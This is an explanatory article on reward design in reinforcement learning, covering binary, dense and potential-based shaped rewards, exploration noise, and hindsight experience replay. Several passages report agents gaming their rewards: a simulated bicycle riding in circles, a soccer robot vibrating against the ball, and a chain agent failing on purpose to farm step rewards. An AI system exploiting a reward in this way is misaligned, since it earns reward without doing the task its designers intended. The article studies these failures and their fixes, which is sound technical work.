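# Binary goals and shaped rewards: how reward design affects exploration and flailing in learning agents

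## How an agent learns from reward, and why it starts by moving at random

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a physics simulator, or a laboratory with a real robot. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. Nobody shows the agent the right action, but a designer has to write the rule that produces the rewards. This rule, called the reward function, expresses what the designer wants the agent to achieve.

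The designer can write the reward rule in two broad ways. It can reward the agent only for reaching its goal, or it can reward the agent along the way for getting closer. The choice affects how the agent explores and whether it learns anything at all. It also affects how the agent behaves after training, which can be wasteful or strange.

### The loop of state, action and reward

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, which for a robot arm might be the angles of the joints and the position of a target. The agent then picks an action, such as a force for each motor. The environment moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. In most current systems the policy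 is a neural network.

The aim of training, in the standard form that *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) sets out, is a policy with the highest expected discounted return. The return adds up the rewards of an episode and gives later ones less weight:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on the 20th step adds 0.83 to the return, and the same reward on the 400th step adds 0.02. Without discounting, an agent that earns 1 for leaving a maze and 0 for everything else gets the same return from a short route as from a very long one.

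Learning shifts probability towards actions that did better than expected. Suppose an agent has two actions, left and right, and takes each half the time. Right pays 1, left pays 0, and the average so far is 0.5. The agent tries right and beats the average by 0.5, so the update raises the probability of right, say from 50% to 55%. A try of left falls short by 0.5 and has the same effect, because it makes left less likely. For a neural network with weights θ, a common form of the rule is

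change in θ = α (G − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

Here b is the expected return, α sets the size of the step, and the last term is the direction in which the weights must move to make the action more probable. If every attempt fails and earns 0, the expected return is also 0, so the bracket is zero and the weights don't change. The same happens if every attempt succeeds and earns 1, because the expected return is then 1.

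*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a video-generating model on puzzles and rewarded it only for complete solutions. On mazes, 1,000 training steps raised the success rate from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots with lines, the rate began at 2.4% and ended at 2.5%. The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle. At a 2.4% success rate, about four in five groups of eight attempts (a size chosen for illustration) would contain no success to compare with the failures. The lack of improvement on FlowFree is consistent with this calculation, but the two puzzles differ in more than their starting success rates, so the contrast between them is not a clean test.

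### Binary, sparse, dense and shaped rewards

A single example helps distinguish the terms for different kinds of reward, which are easy to confuse. A robot hand at position x has to reach a target at position g. After an action, the hand is at x′, and its remaining distance to the target is ‖x′ − g‖.

A binary reward has two values, one for success and one for everything else:

r = 1 if ‖x′ − g‖ ≤ ε, otherwise r = 0

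The tolerance ε might be 5 centimetres. Work on goal-reaching agents often uses a reward of 0 for success and −1 otherwise, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes. That reward is also binary, but every step short of the goal lowers the agent's total reward, even without discounting.

Sparse is a statement about frequency. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines the density of a reward as

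D = (transitions that pay more than the base reward) / (all transitions)

where a transition is one possible move from a state to the next. The reward is sparse when D is above zero but far below 1. If the hand moves within a cube one metre on a side, a 5-centimetre tolerance takes in about one part in 1,900 of the space. Widen the tolerance to 50 centimetres around a target at the centre, and it takes in about half. The reward is binary in both cases and sparse only in the first. What the agent actually meets depends on its policy as well, so a reward that a beginner almost never receives can become an everyday event later in training.

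A dense reward varies at most steps. The obvious one here is the negative distance:

r = −‖x′ − g‖

The agent receives a reward of −0.40 when its hand is 40 centimetres from the target and −0.39 at 39 centimetres, so it can tell better positions from worse ones long before it first touches the target.

A shaped reward contains payments for partial progress, which the designer puts in to speed up learning:

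r = (binary reward) + c (‖x − g‖ − ‖x′ − g‖)

The designer chooses the weight c. Shaping can also replace the original reward entirely, so the negative distance above counts as shaped if the designer cared only about reaching the target. The formula with c rewards the change in distance rather than nearness itself, which matters a good deal for the simulated bicycle.

### Where the early movement comes from

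Before training, the weights of the network are random numbers, and the forces it sends to the motors bear no useful relation to where the target is. Designers then add more randomness on purpose. *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum* (2024), on a controller that has to hold a pendulum upright, writes the arrangement in two lines:

in training: action = policy(observation) + noise

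in application: action = policy(observation)

The noise is there because learning alone changes the policy too slowly to produce much new experience. Some algorithms get the same effect without a separate noise term by sampling each action from probabilities the network outputs.

The kind of noise added to an agent's actions can determine whether it learns a task. Gaussian noise draws a new random push at every step, and the pushes largely cancel, so a hundred of them typically add up to about ten times a single push. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise starts each value from the previous one, so a push to the left tends to continue to the left for a while. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues, 2022) compares the two on Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has the speed to climb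 out. Reaching the goal adds 100 to the reward, and using force reduces it. When noise alone drove the car, with no learning, both kinds gave nearly the same return, about −30. When learning was switched on, the agents with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise solved the task and the agents with Gaussian noise failed. The reward also makes standing still a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves although a very different one would do better. A car that never uses its engine earns zero, which is more than it would earn by using force and failing to reach the goal.

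*A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews later experiments in which noise with an intermediate amount of correlation from step to step worked best. Across six simulated tasks, Hollenstein and colleagues found that larger noise generally took the agent through a wider range of states, but in most of the tasks this was associated with worse performance. Reducing the noise during training generally helped.

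Flailing, meaning large and apparently aimless movement, can have two causes. In its first hour of training, an arm swings about because its weights are random and the designer has added noise. This flailing fades as the agent learns. If the arm still swings about after training, with the noise off, the swinging is part of the policy, perhaps because it earned reward, because it was not penalized, or because training settled in a local optimum. This kind usually persists however long training continues under the same reward function, and the remedy is to change the reward.

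Switching off the noise is the natural way to tell exploration from learned movement, but it needs some care. SAC, a widely used algorithm, keeps the policy's randomness near a fixed target throughout training, even when the best policy has no randomness, so some of a trained agent's jitter may be leftover exploration. Violent movement also doesn't prove that an agent has learned badly. Hollenstein and colleagues point to earlier work in which "bang-bang" control, which jumps between full force in one direction and full force in the other, did surprisingly well on many benchmarks. An agent that never receives its reward has nothing to learn from, so it may still be moving at random after a million steps.

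### A corridor and a chain

How long random movement takes to find a reward depends on what a mistake costs. Picture a corridor of 20 cells with a wall at one end and an exit at the other. The agent starts against the wall and steps left or right with equal probability; a step into the wall leaves it where it is. Getting from the first cell to the second takes 2 steps on average, from the second to the third 4, from the third to the fourth 6, and so on up to 40 for the last. The sum is 420. (If the agent bounces off the wall instead of wasting the step, the answer is 400, the square of the distance.)

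Now take a chain of 20 two-way choices in which one option leads forward and the other sends the agent back to the start. Let E(n) be the average number of steps needed to get n choices right in a row. The agent must first get n − 1 right, then choose once more, and half the time that choice throws it back to the beginning. So

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + ½E(n), which gives E(n) = 2^(n+1) − 2

For 20 choices this comes to 2,097,150 steps, about 5,000 times as many as in the corridor. Yet the two tasks are equally sparse, because each has 40 possible moves, only one of which earns a reward. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* argues that sparsity alone is a poor guide to difficulty, and these two tasks support this.

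Suppose the designer of the chain adds a reward of 1 for every correct choice. An agent that repeats rewarded choices and drops unrewarded ones has to discover each correct choice only once. Its first guess is right half the time, and a wrong guess uses one step and sends it back to the start. The agent needs 125 steps in total on average, and 230 in the worst case. Actual algorithms adjust probabilities gradually and would need many more steps, but doubling the chain's length shows that the number of steps grows in a different way than it does without the added rewards.

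| Average steps to reach the end | Length 20 | Length 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, random steps | 420 | 1,640 |
| Chain, random choices | 2,097,150 | about 2.2 trillion |
| Chain, a reward for each correct choice | 125 | 450 |

The "deep-sea" problem in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) is a version of the chain. A boat has to go right N times in a row to reach a chest, and each episode lasts N steps. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)^N, so with N = 20 it needs about a million episodes on average. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) still uses the problem as a test. Random choice takes this long partly because it is a poor method of exploration. The 2017 paper also describes an agent that remembers what each action did, goes right wherever it has learned how, and guesses elsewhere. That agent needs (N + 1)/2 episodes on average, or 10.5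 for N = 20, with no reward for correct steps before the chest.

An older result makes the same point with an even simpler reward. Earlier analyses had concluded that an agent starting without information could need exponentially many steps to reach a goal. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that penalizing each action is enough to avoid this. The algorithm they studied, Q-learning, estimates the value of each action in each state. If all the estimates start at zero and every action earns a reward of −1, the actions the agent has tried soon have lower estimates than those it hasn't, so it moves on to the untried ones. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons put the worst case for n states at order n³ steps. For the chain, that means thousands of steps, compared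 with millions when choosing at random. The proof assumes that actions have fixed effects and that the agent can recognise a state it has visited before. A robot arm fits these assumptions less well because its joints are never in exactly the same position twice.

Most systems still explore by adding randomness. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) notes that practical algorithms often rely on random exploration even though, in theory, it can take exponentially long. This suggests that many tasks people care about are closer to the corridor than to the chain.

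### What guidance adds

If random movement sometimes reaches the goal, a dense reward may only speed up learning. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation. One version of the reward subtracted 1 per step and gave 100 at the target. The other also depended on the direction and size of each movement. The agent with the simpler reward learned more slowly but reached the same performance by the end.

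In the chain, the agent learns only with guidance, but the designer had to know which choices were correct in order to reward them. Usually the designer has to guess. Rewarding a robot hand for closeness to its target assumes that the path there is more or less straight. If a barrier stands between them, the hand gets the most reward by pressing against the near side, because any way around begins by moving away from the target. According to the process-engineering survey, distance-based rewards can create local optima like this one, which the task itself did not have.

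Rewarding each correct step can teach an agent to avoid the goal. Suppose an episode of the chain lasts up to 200 steps but ends early if the agent reaches the goal, and that each correct step and the goal itself are worth 1. An agent that goes straight to the goal receives 20 step rewards and finishes with 21. An agent that makes 19 correct choices, returns to the start by making a wrong one on purpose, and repeats this until the episode ends receives 190. The binary reward avoids this problem because it rewards only reaching the goal, but an agent choosing at random may never receive it. Step rewards reach the agent almost immediately, but they rely on the designer's assumption that an agent on the right path will continue to the end.

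## A simulated bicycle that rode in circles, and which added rewards leave the goal unchanged

In the best-known failure of that assumption, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, rewarded a learning agent for steering a simulated bicycle towards its goal, and the agent learned to ride in circles. A year later, three computer scientists worked out which added rewards leave the goal unchanged and so can never cause this problem.

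### Learning to balance, then to steer

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, divided the task into staying upright and then riding to a particular place. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the balancing half for a Danish physics magazine. At each step the agent received five numbers: the tilt of the bicycle, the speed and acceleration of the tilt, the angle of the handlebars and how fast they were turning. It chose a torque for the handlebars and could also shift the rider's weight to one side. The only reward was a penalty for falling over.

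The learning method, Sarsa(λ), keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return to expect after action a in state s. At each step it moves the estimate for the current state and action a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. The λ refers to a fading record of recent actions. When the bicycle falls, the method uses this record to adjust the estimates for all of those actions, giving the latest the most weight. With Randløv and Alstrøm's settings (λ = 0.95, γ = 0.99), an action's weight halves about every 11 steps.

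The longest of the first 151 rides covered seven metres. Later rides covered 30 to 40 metres. The 40 agents fell about 500 times on average before they could balance for 1,000 seconds, at which point training stopped. The reward for balancing was binary, but agents early in training had plenty to learn from because they fell so often.

A bicycle that can barely balance will hardly ever reach a distant goal by accident, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for driving towards the goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of the result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on shaping. In the first experiments, the agent was not penalised for driving away from the goal, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

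Riding in circles earned reward because the agent was rewarded for moving toward the goal but not penalised for moving away. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal is a kilometre away and the agent earns 1 for every metre it gets closer. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer on one half of the lap and 60 metres farther away on the other, so each lap earns 60. Seventeen laps earn 1,020, which is more than the 1,000 it would earn by riding straight to the goal, where the ride ends.

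That is probably only part of the explanation. Riding straight to the goal earns about three times as much reward per metre as circling, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its value. The agent therefore gains little from the prospect of endless laps and would do better to keep heading for the goal, so the circles look more like a local optimum. A bicycle that starts to lean stays up by steering into the lean, which turns it, and the agent received no penalty for the part of the turn that led away from the goal. Cook (2004) wrote in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* that this approach took 1,700 practice rides to learn and that the bicycle still couldn't ride in a straight line, which fits this reading.

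Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues (2026), in *Path following and stabilization of a bicycle model*, deliberately trained agents to ride a simulated bicycle in full circles, as well as through slaloms and lane changes, at 2 to 7 metres per second. The training moved from easier to harder tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in simulation for use on a real bicycle. Their reward still combines terms for balance, speed and steering.

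### A reward that takes back what it gave

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Besides the bicycle, they describe a soccer robot that earned a reward for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. In both cases the agent could undo its progress without penalty and then earn the reward for the same progress again.

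Klassen reduces the bicycle to a row of four positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move earns a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. Rewards are not discounted. To encourage the agent to head for the goal, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move to the right that doesn't reach it. Those moves now earn 2 and a move to the left still earns −1, so a step forward and a step back earn a total of 1.

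To correct this, give each position a score, called its potential, and make the added reward equal to the change in potential. The four positions, from left to right, have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A move right still earns an extra 3, but a move left now loses an extra 3. The table shows an agent that starts at the left end.

| | Original reward | 3 added for each move right | Change in potential added |
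|---|---|---|---|
| One move right | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One move left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Right and back again | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| 498 times right and back, then to the goal | −899 | 604 | −890 |

In the last column, every trip to the goal earns exactly 9 more than it did originally, however long the agent takes. With the simple bonus, dawdling for nearly a thousand moves raises the total from 106 to 604. The same fix would work for the soccer robot. If contact with the ball has a potential of 1 and everything else has 0, touching the ball adds 1 to the reward and losing it subtracts 1, so vibrating gains nothing. In the chain of choices in the previous section, the agent earned 190 by repeatedly making 19 correct choices, failing on purpose and starting over. If the potential were the number of correct choices, the agent would lose all 19 added rewards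 each time it failed on purpose.

With discounting, the shaping reward that Ng and colleagues propose for a move from state s to state s′ is

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential. Their theorem states that for any such F, a policy is optimal for the original reward plus F exactly when it is optimal for the original reward alone. The proof takes a few lines. Let the agent pass through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping adds to its return

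[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, and so does every later pair. After T steps only the two ends of the sum remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows. The shaping then changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. This change is the same for every policy, so their ranking stays the same, and a nearly optimal policy remains as close to optimal as it was.

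The factor γ in front of Φ(s′) is easy to forget, and the plain change in distance in the previous section leaves it out. Take γ = 0.99 and two neighbouring states with potentials of 0 and 3. The move up gives a reward of 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. The move back gives −3, but it comes a step later, so it is discounted to −2.97 and the round trip adds up to zero. Without the factor, the move up would give the full 3, and each round trip from the lower state would yield a net gain of 0.03. That gain is harmless when every move carries a penalty of 1, but it may not be when moves carry no penalty.

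Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy score best in some task. Without discounting, if F isn't a difference of potentials, it adds up to different totals along two routes between the same two states, say 5 on the first and 3 on the second. If the original reward favours the second route by 1, adding F puts the first route ahead by 1, and the agent learns the worse route.

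This converse applies to a designer who knows nothing about the task; one who knows the task has more freedom in choosing added rewards. In Klassen's row of positions, a bonus of 1.5 for each move right is not a difference of potentials, but it is harmless because a step forward and a step back still lose 0.5 in total. If the penalty for each move were only 0.5, the same two steps would gain 0.5, and the agent would benefit from repeating them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the best policies of a given task, which include more than the potential-based ones.

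### The same best policy, reached by different exploration

An agent that learns estimates has to begin with some numbers in its table, often zeros. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping amounts to choosing those numbers. Take two Q-learning agents. The first receives shaping rewards and starts from estimates Q(s,a). The second receives no shaping and starts from Q(s,a) + Φ(s). After a move with original reward r, each corrects its estimate by a fraction of an error:

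first agent: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a)

second agent: r + γ [max Q(s′,·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]

Multiplying out the second line gives the first. Given the same experience, the two agents therefore always make the same corrections, and their estimates for every action in a state differ by the same amount, Φ(s). Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state, so agents using those rules also behave alike. The result extends to Sarsa and to versions that keep a fading record of past actions, like the one used for the bicycle. For a task with a finite list of states, Wiewiora advises adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates in the table instead of using shaping rewards.

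The equivalence explains why this shaping has a mild effect. It adds the same number to the estimate for every action in a state, so on the first visit it gives the agent no reason to prefer any of them. The potential of the next state enters the estimate only after the agent has tried an action and seen where it leads. The starting numbers matter less as the agent gains experience. By contrast, the agent kept receiving Randløv and Alstrøm's first reward on every lap, during the half that brought it closer to the goal.

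Starting numbers can still decide how an agent explores, as Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Speed for Robot Control*, worked out for binary rewards. Suppose every move short of the goal pays r. An agent that never found the goal would see its estimates settle at r/(1 − γ). If all estimates start at some value Q₀, the first correction, with learning rate α, is

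new estimate = Q₀ + α(1 − γ) [r/(1 − γ) − Q₀]

With r = 0, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, an estimate that starts at 1 falls to 0.99 when the agent tries the action. Untried actions then look better, so the agent works through them systematically. An estimate that starts at 0 stays at 0, and the agent wanders at random. An estimate that starts at −1 rises to −0.99, so the agent comes to favour whatever it has already done. Matignon and colleagues call this "moving round in circles". They didn't plot it for their maze because the robot took too long to reach the goal. The bicycle circled for a different reason, since this agent earns nothing by going round.

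The maze was a grid of 20 by 20 cells in which a move had its intended result only 60% of the time. Agents with optimistic starting values found the goal sooner in the first trials than agents that began at zero. In later trials they took longer because they were still exploring, and higher starting values led to more exploration.

This also explains the success of the penalty of −1 per action that Koenig and Simmons studied. With γ = 0.9, a constant potential of 10 gives F = 9 − 10 = −1 at every step. Until the agent first reaches the goal, the penalty therefore has the same effect as using no penalty and starting all the estimates at 10.

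Two potentials that differ only by a constant can affect exploration in opposite ways. Consider a cell 10 steps from the goal, again with γ = 0.9 and estimates that start at zero. If the potential is minus the distance, a step closer earns 1.9 and a step away earns 0.1. Because even the wrong step earns a positive reward, an agent that tries it first will rate it above untried actions and tend to repeat it. If the potential is 100 minus the distance, a step closer earns −8.1 and a step away earns −9.9, so the agent keeps turning to actions it hasn't tried. The best policy is the same for both potentials, and in each a step closer earns 1.8 more than a step away.

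Matignon and colleagues warn that rewards for progress and potential-based shaping are both risky, but their maze supports only half of the warning. They describe a reward of minus the squared distance to the goal, with which the robot first learns and then unlearns. Dead ends near the goal become more and more attractive, and after a few trials the robot seldom gets out of one. But that reward depends on distance, and the theorem covers only rewards for changes in a potential. They prefer to keep the reward binary and start the estimates slightly higher in cells near the goal. This sped up learning a great deal, and the robot had no trouble with dead ends even where the higher estimates were misleading. By Wiewiora's result, this method is equivalent to potential-based shaping.

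They also tested a pendulum that must swing itself upright with a weak motor. The usual dense reward, the height of the tip, gave disappointing results when the estimates started at zero. With a binary reward for being nearly upright, learning was very hard when the estimates started at zero and easier when they started at 0.1. After 10,000 trials, all the versions kept the pendulum up for about the same time, around 14 seconds, so the reward and starting estimates mainly affected how quickly the agents learned.

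### Where the guarantee stops

After the other terms in the sum cancel, a term for the final state remains, γᵀΦ(s_T), and it may not be zero in an episode that ends. Suppose there is no discounting, the reward for a fall is −10, and the potential is the number of metres gained. A reckless rider gains 40 metres and falls, while a careful one gains 20 and is still upright when time runs out. The careful rider scores higher on the original reward, 0 to −10, but shaping puts the reckless rider ahead, 30 to 20. The designer can prevent this by giving every end state a potential of zero, so that the last step cancels the shaping reward added so far. In Klassen's example, the goal could keep its potential of 9 only because every episode ended there.

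For some learning rules, potential-based shaping has no effect. The rule in the previous section uses the difference between the return of an attempt, G, and the expected return, b. Shaping lowers both by Φ(s₀), so the update stays the same, and an agent that always fails still learns nothing. Q-learning and Sarsa do benefit, because they update an action's value before the full return is known, based partly on the estimated value of the next state. The potential adds some information to that estimate before the agent has ever reached the goal. Many current algorithms combine both kinds of update and so benefit partly.

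Wiewiora's proof also assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action. A neural network has no such entries, so correcting its output for one state changes its output for others, and designers can't directly set its starting values. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still be useful with neural networks, since any function of the state can serve as a potential. The theorem of Ng and colleagues still holds, but it describes the best policy, which a network may never find.

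A poorly chosen potential can slow learning badly even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the agent must find a goal, starting estimates below their true values can make the search exponentially long. The robot hand in the previous section, with a barrier between it and its target, is another example. If the potential is minus the distance to the target, the best policy still goes round the barrier, but that route begins with a loss. An agent that judges moves by the next state may be slow to discover that it gets the loss back later.

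The ideal potential for each state is the return that the best policy would earn from it. A mistake then brings an immediate penalty equal to the agent's long-run loss, so the agent never has to look more than one step ahead. A designer who knew those returns would not need to train the agent, but a rough estimate can work. For a grid in which a move succeeds 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the number of steps to the goal divided by 0.8. For a version in which the agent must collect four flags in order before going to the goal, they based the potential on the number of flags already collected.

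### How much experience shaping saves

A proof that shaping does no harm leaves open how much good it does. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved a bound on this for an algorithm that explores systematically. The designer supplies a guide Ṽ(s), a guess at the best return obtainable from each state, together with a factor β such that the true value is never more than β times the guess. The measure of learning is regret, the total return the agent misses, compared with the best policy, over T episodes. Apart from logarithms and smaller terms, regret grows no faster than

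H β Ṽmax √(N A T)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, Ṽmax the largest value of the guide and A the number of actions. The important quantity is N, the number of states that the guide can't rule out. Suppose the best policy earns 0.9 from some junction, and the guide rates the left-hand corridor at 0.4 with β = 1.5. The corridor is then worth at most 0.6. The algorithm soon stops turning left, and every state that it can reach only by turning left drops out of the search.

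Without a guide, the bound uses the total number of states instead of N, and H instead of βṼmax. The average regret per episode scales with √(N/T), so if the guide rules out half the states, the agent needs about half as many episodes to reach the same average. The saving from replacing H with βṼmax comes partly from knowing how much total reward is possible. In a maze where an agent can earn at most 1, a guide that rated every state at 1 would provide the same saving.

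In simulated mazes with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the guided algorithm generally did better than the unguided version. The guide helped most in a double corridor, where the agent started in the middle and the guide could rule out one side, and much less in a single corridor, where there was nothing to rule out. Moderate errors in the guide (β of 1.2 or 1.5) made little difference, but large errors reduced performance, especially in the corridors, where only a few paths lead to the goal.

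The assumptions behind these results are generous. Gupta and colleagues made the guide by multiplying each correct value by a random factor, so it was never badly wrong about the direction of the goal. Their algorithm also uses the guide to cap its estimates and scale its exploration bonuses, whereas most designers only add a term to the reward. Gupta and colleagues say that potential-based shaping is rare in practice, and that most applications use hand-made rewards that may change the best policy.

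If nobody can supply a good potential, the agent may be able to learn one. *SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own estimates of future return as the potential. The agent plans by simulating many sequences of actions and keeping those with the highest predicted return. When the reward is 0 almost everywhere, all the sequences score the same, so the agent in effect chooses at random. Differences in potential can help it distinguish between them. Because successes are rare, average estimates of return also stay close to zero, so *SLOPE* trains the estimates to lean towards the better outcomes. Across more than 30 simulated tasks, and on real robots, the method did better than planners that predict the plain reward.

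The cancellation in the proof requires a fixed potential, but a learned potential changes during training. If the agent gains γΦ(s₁) under one version of the potential and loses Φ(s₁) under the next, the two terms don't fully cancel. Li and colleagues therefore claim the guarantee only for each fixed snapshot of the potential. The method also starts from demonstrations of successful behaviour. Without those or a chance success, the agent's estimates would initially contain no information about where the goal is.

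*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) shows that changing the reward can greatly affect an agent's success even when the best policy stays the same. The agents had to find an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sent the agent back to the start, so it had to remember where the path went. The researchers kept the task fixed and varied the reward. The table gives success rates after 20 million steps for agents with five kinds of neural memory.

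| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the end, nothing else | 14–20% |
| Also 0.1 for each advance along the path | 26–75% |
| Also a tiny payment for re-entering known cells | 2–7% |
| Also a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path | 0% |

The rewards for re-entering known cells came as often as the rewards for progress, but the agents did worse with them than with no added rewards. The density measure in the previous section would not show this, because it only counts how often a reward arrives. Malegaonkar and colleagues propose also checking whether an agent could predict the reward without remembering what the task requires it to remember, in which case the reward does nothing to train the memory, and whether the reward for the next step misrepresents the value of exploring.

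The penalty of 1/128 left the best policy unchanged, yet no agent succeeded, because looking for the path was penalized and staying on known ground was not. Koenig and Simmons's much larger penalty had helped exploration, but it applied to every action, so their agent couldn't avoid it by staying where it was. When Malegaonkar and colleagues kept the penalty and added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar cells, success rates rose to between 13% and 59%.

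## A robot arm that did better with a pass-or-fail reward

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated robot arm that OpenAI researchers trained to push, slide and lift objects. The arm learned all three tasks with a binary reward, but only once the researchers changed what it stored after a failed attempt. With rewards based on distance, it learned none of them.

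### A puzzle with too many patterns

The paper introduces the technique with a puzzle. The agent sees a row of n bits, each 0 or 1, and a target row. Each action flips one bit, and an episode lasts n steps. The reward is −1 for every step that doesn't produce the target row. A person would compare the two rows and flip the bits that differ, but an untrained network doesn't have that rule.

With 13 bits there are 8,192 patterns, and an episode visits at most 14 of them, so an agent that flips bits at random matches a random target at most once in 585 episodes on average. With 50 bits it would need about 22 trillion episodes. Deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, solved the puzzle up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 bits with the hindsight technique.

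Better exploration would not have closed this gap. The penalty of −1 per step led Koenig and Simmons's agents to search systematically, but their worst-case search time grows with the number of states, and 50 bits have about 10¹⁵ states. A dense reward equal to minus the number of bits that differ from the goal would work here, because every correct flip raises it by 1. Andrychowicz and colleagues wanted a method that didn't require the designer to know the task so well.

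### How a failure becomes a success

In a four-bit example, the agent starts at 0000 and the target is 1111. The agent flips the first bit, the third, the first again and then the second. It ends at 0110, so it fails.

| Bit flipped | New row | Reward if the target is 1111 | Reward if the target is 0110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| Third | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| First | 0010 | −1 | −1 |
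| Second | 0110 | −1 | 0 |

The agent keeps its past steps in a memory, the replay buffer, and trains on random samples from it. Each record holds a state, a goal, an action, a reward and the next state. After the episode, the algorithm stores the four steps as they happened, then stores a second copy with 0110 as the goal and the rewards recomputed. The second copy correctly shows a way to get from 0000 to 0110, though an indirect one.

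Without the second copy, every reward is −1, and with the paper's discount factor of 0.98 the estimates for every action drift towards −50. The second copy contains a step that earned 0. Because the network receives the goal as an input, it can learn from many such records that flipping a bit that differs from the goal is a good move, and apply this to goals it has never reached.

The technique requires off-policy learning, meaning a method that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. Q-learning is one. It moves the estimate for an action towards

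r′ + γ max Q(s′, ·, g′)

where g′ is the substituted goal and r′ the recomputed reward. Nothing in this expression depends on why the agent took the action, and flipping a bit has the same effect whatever the target is.

The update rule in the first section, by contrast, averages over actions that the policy itself selected. Suppose the policy flips the second bit 90% of the time for one target and 1% of the time for another. If episodes from the first target were relabelled with the second, most of the actions in the average would be ones the policy hardly ever takes for that target. Off-policy methods usually learn from slightly older versions of the same policy, so the mismatch between the recorded actions and the current policy is small. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* that replacing the goal makes it much larger.

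### Pushing, sliding and lifting

The simulated arm had seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, it had to move a box to a target on the table with its fingers locked. In the sliding task, the target was out of reach, so the arm had to hit a puck with the right force. In the pick-and-place task, the target was in the air. The reward was 0 when the object was within a set tolerance of the target and −1 otherwise. For the tests, Andrychowicz and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the object finished within 7 centimetres of the target, or 20 centimetres for sliding.

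The learner was DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous movements that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their return. During training, one action in five was entirely random and the others had a little noise added. Over five runs with different random seeds, DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. Adding a reward for rarely visited states helped somewhat with sliding but not with the other two tasks. With hindsight experience replay, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

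The choice of substitute goals mattered most for sliding. The simplest version uses the object's final position. A better version uses, for each step, four or eight positions that the object reached later in the same episode. It was the only version that came close to solving the sliding task fully. Positions from anywhere in the training history worked less well.

Relabelling teaches the arm little until the object moves. If the arm misses the box, the box ends where it began, and every step in the second copy counts as a success whatever the arm did. An arm moving at random will sometimes knock a box across a table, but it will almost never grasp and lift one. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore started half of the pick-and-place episodes with the box already in the gripper, and they couldn't train the arm on the task without doing this. They later found that putting some of the targets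 on the table was enough, presumably because the arm could then learn to handle the box before it had to lift it.

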